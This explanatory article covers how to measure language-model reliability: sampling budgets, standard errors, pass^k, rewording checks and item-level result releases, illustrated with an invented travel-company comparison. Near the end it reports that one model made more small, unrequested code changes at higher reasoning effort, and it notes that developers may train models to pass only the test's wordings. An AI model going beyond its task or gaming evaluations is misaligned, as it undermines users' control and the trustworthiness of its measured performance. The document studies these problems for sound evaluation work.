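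Testers often adjust the prompt or settings until a model performs well. The Network warns against doing this on the items used for the final score, calling it one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, with a handful more for first experiments. On a 1,000-item benchmark, that leaves 200 to 300 items for the final score, which gives a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points at 80% accuracy. A tester who changes little can tune on far fewer items.

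### Dividing a budget

If a test has n items, w wordings of each item and r runs of each wording, the squared standard error of the average score is

I/n + W/(nw) + R/(nwr).

I is the variance between items, W the variance between wordings of the same item, and R the variance between runs of the same wording. Adding items shrinks all three terms, adding wordings shrinks the W and R terms, and adding runs shrinks only the R term. The table shows ways to use 1,000 calls to test a model that averages 80%, assuming I is 0.10 and W and R are each 0.03.

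| Items | Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error (points) | What it measures besides the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | Nothing |
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | Consistency |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | Robustness and consistency, mixed together |
| 250 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | Both, separately |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 3.3 | Both, in more detail but on few items |

Running as many items as possible, once each, gives the most precise average. Any other plan trades some of that precision for other information. Separating the effect of wording from chance requires both different wordings and repeated runs of each.

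The tester can save calls by repeating only some of the items. For example, they can run all 1,000 items once, then pick 150 at random and run each of those four more times with the original wording and once with each of four rewordings. This takes 2,200 calls instead of the 9,000 needed to do the same for every item. The average still has a standard error of 1.3 points. The estimate of pass^5 has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to easily tell the predictable model (80%) from the erratic one (33%).

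### Two wordings of half the items

Faghih and colleagues used their own data to test a plan that needs even fewer queries. The model gets two wordings of a random half of the items, so the plan takes as many queries as one ordinary run of the benchmark. They simulated this 2,000 times for each model and benchmark, and counted an estimate as good enough if it fell within 5 points of the full-data value in at least 95% of the simulations.

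The average over wordings met this standard for every model on five of the six benchmarks. On MATH-500, where half the items meant only 53 problems, it met the standard for 29% of the models, compared with 43% for ordinary accuracy on the same problems. The chance that a model succeeds on both wordings was harder to estimate. That estimate met the standard for every model on the four benchmarks with at least 600 items, but for only about half of the models on TruthfulQA. Using three wordings on a third of the items was worse, with this measure missing the standard for most models on MMLU and BFCL.

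Faghih and colleagues compared their estimates with accuracy on the same half of the items, so the comparison leaves out the precision lost by dropping the other half. In the table above, that loss raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.6 points. A tolerance of 5 points is also too wide for choosing between close competitors. The plan is still a sensible first check of whether wording matters for a given model.

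### Accuracy on this benchmark and on others like it

A standard error depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

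Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy usually have about the same estimate but different uncertainty. One run of the predictable model on 100 items shows that its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. The travel company needs generalized accuracy to choose a model, because future customers will send new requests. If it later reruns a fixed set of critical cases to see whether an upgrade broke any of them, it needs benchmark accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models on GPQA Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

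Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a mixed model, the type of regression that Długosz and colleagues used on GSM-Symbolic. The regression uses all the results together to estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, it gave narrower confidence intervals than plain averaging. The added precision comes from further assumptions about the data, and the tester can check only some of them.

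The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. One task involves answering questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. This breakdown would be more useful than the average to a company planning to retry failures.

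NIST also found that the estimated difficulty of GPQA Diamond questions was only weakly related to the difficulty their writers had assigned. The writers' labels may therefore be an unreliable way to divide questions into "easy" and "hard" subsets for reporting.

It isn't always clear which kind of accuracy a published standard error describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 scientific tasks, and 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 mostly engineering tasks. Each model ran every task at least ten times. Anthropic explains that on two-thirds of the science tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs would do little to reduce it.

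The smaller errors, however, come from treating every run as a separate task. For Fable 5.1's 55.8% over 990 runs, this method gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Unless the 66 tasks are all about equally hard, the standard error for generalized accuracy must be larger. Part of the apparent difference between the two benchmarks may therefore come from how the errors were calculated.

### Checking the wordings and the marks

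Testers can copy Faghih and colleagues' filter for rewordings. The filter treated a rewording as a near copy if it shared more than 80% of its words with the original. In addition to judgments of meaning, it used a smaller model to check that the original and the rewording implied each other. Checking both directions helps catch a rewording that drops a condition, because the original may still imply the rewording even though the rewording doesn't imply the original.

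A person should read a random sample of the remaining rewordings. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the remaining rewordings are faulty.

Marking needs a similar check against human judgment. The Network also advises reading the transcripts of failed runs. Anthropic did this for DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, and found that hidden tests had failed some valid solutions for being more thorough than the reference solution. For CritPt, a physics benchmark with 71 problems, Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements that were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted.

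The rules for refusals can matter even more. Fable 5.1's safeguards block many security-related tasks, so the benchmarking firm Vals AI, in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), used older Claude models as a fallback for blocked tasks. On one benchmark, SRE Bench, the fallback was used on 74% of the tasks. The score was 22.9% with the fallback and 10.7% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. The 10.7% figure is the relevant one for customers unless their software has the same fallback.

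### An invented report on two models

The travel company tests models F and G on 600 past requests. A single fare rule determines the refund in 400 of them, and several rules interact in the other 200. Each model answers every request five times in its original wording and once in each of four rewordings. The table gives the results, plus or minus one standard error.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
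| Overall score | 90.0% ± 0.5 | 87.8% ± 1.1 |
| One-rule requests | 94.0% ± 0.5 | 99.0% ± 0.2 |
| Several-rule requests | 82.0% ± 1.2 | 65.5% ± 3.2 |
| Reliable share (five wordings) | 55% ± 1.9 | 79% ± 1.5 |
| Pass^5 | 61% ± 1.9 | 83% ± 1.4 |
| Pass@2 | 98.7% ± 0.2 | 89.5% ± 1.0 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.022 | $0.034 |

F's lead in the overall score is 2.2 points with a standard error of 1.2, so it could be due to chance. The differences in the other rows are clear.

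If a clerk reads every draft and asks for another when the first is wrong, F is the better choice. F produces a correct decision within two attempts for 98.7% of requests, compared with 89.5% for G, and it is cheaper. G tends to repeat its mistakes, so a second attempt seldom helps. This assumes that the clerk notices the errors.

Without a clerk, the better choice depends on which requests the model handles, despite G's higher pass^5. Each customer normally asks once, so if the model handles every request, F gets 10% wrong and G about 12%. But the company's booking system can identify requests that involve only one rule. If the model handles only those and staff take the rest, F gets 24 of 400 wrong and G gets 4. G is then much better, since a wrong payment costs far more than the extra cent per answer.

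The reliable share and pass^5 also help distinguish failures that recur from those that are intermittent. G's failures mostly recur, so the company can find them in testing and keep similar requests away from the model. F's are mostly intermittent, so a customer whom F refuses on Monday might get the money on Tuesday by rewording the request, which is hard to defend to the customer who asked only once.

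### The Princeton comment

In January 2026, NIST invited comments on another draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft gives voluntary guidance on running benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers who developed the twelve measures of agent reliability, objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

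They also ask evaluators to vary wordings and working conditions, record how confident the agent is, and report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages. Claims about a model should state whether a person will supervise it. They write that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting people but inadequate for working alone. This applies to F, which has 90% accuracy.

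If an agent is rightly confident in a correct answer but the answer key is wrong, the test records overconfidence as well as an error. Removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench improved predictability scores for almost every agent.

The comment's claim that the four dimensions of reliability are independent of capability is too strong, because the group's own tracker shows a close link between reliability and accuracy.

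### What developers publish

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes more than a list of scores. Results are normally averages of five runs at maximum effort, some have standard errors, and charts for two coding benchmarks plot the score against the cost per task at each effort level. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 77.9% under partial scoring and 41.7% under strict scoring. Readers who saw only the first figure could badly overestimate how often the model finishes a task.

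Most rows in the card's summary table still contain a single average for each model. Five runs per item are enough to calculate pass^5 as well, so adding it would only take more space in the table.

Limits on reliability can be calculated from some published figures. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts (pass@4). If the attempts were independent, the model would solve between about 61% and 74% of the tasks on all four attempts (pass^4). So it can solve nearly every task but would fail at least once in four attempts on a quarter or more of them.

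OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in an update to its alignment section, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Releasing results item by item

Readers need the result for each item to check such limits or to calculate a measure the developer left out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes making the release of these results a standard part of publishing an evaluation. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, covers 444 models. The archive's format stores the original question, the exact text sent to the model, the settings, the reply and the marks, so that researchers can combine results from different testers without losing track of how each ran the test.

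Researchers can also use an archive of many models' results to look for faulty questions, by calculating the correlation between models' marks on one question and their scores on all the others. The correlation was 0.84 for one MMLU question, which stronger models were much more likely to get right, but near zero or negative for some others. A question that stronger models miss more often than weaker ones may have a wrong answer in the key.

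The main objection is that published questions end up in training data. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The proposal allows for delayed release, restricted access and held-out questions. A tester could also publish the marks for numbered items without their text. That would be enough to calculate pass^k or compare two models item by item, but not to find out why a question looks faulty. The work is modest because the replies already exist and only need converting, checking and uploading.

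### Objections to reporting more numbers

The cost of a test depends heavily on the task. At two or three cents an answer, the travel company's 5,400 calls to each model cost $270 in total. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task on the firm's general index. At that price, 600 tasks cost about $16,000 to run once and $143,000 to run nine times. Running all 600 once and repeating only a random 60 of them would cost about $29,000, with a standard error for pass^5 of up to 6.5 points.

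Reporting more numbers also gives a developer more chances to pick flattering ones. The Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before they get access to the model. This stops a tester from quietly choosing subsets afterwards. Item-level results also let others try other subsets.

Developers may also train models to do well on the new measures. This is useful if a model learns to handle every wording of a request, but it is a problem if the model learns only the wordings in the test, so testers should keep some wordings private or write new ones for each round. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that NIST announced a programme in August 2026 that runs models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme is voluntary and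 starts with image analysis, so it can't yet help anyone choosing a model to handle refunds.

The most tempting mistake is to combine the new numbers into one reliability score. The average of overall score, reliable share and pass^5 is 69% for F and 83% for G. A company that used this average would choose G even if a clerk checked every draft, a case where F is clearly better. The Princeton comment recommends a separate score for each dimension of reliability, but its claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is based on an average of three of those scores.

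The overall score on a single benchmark can also hide a trade-off. FrontierCode, a programming test, measures both whether an agent's code works and whether the agent stayed within the task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 passed more of the correctness checks as its reasoning effort rose, but above medium effort its overall score fell because it made more small, unrequested changes. High effort therefore suits a team that wants working code and doesn't mind extra edits. The overall score is a good guide only for a team that needs each change kept narrow, which is better served by medium effort.
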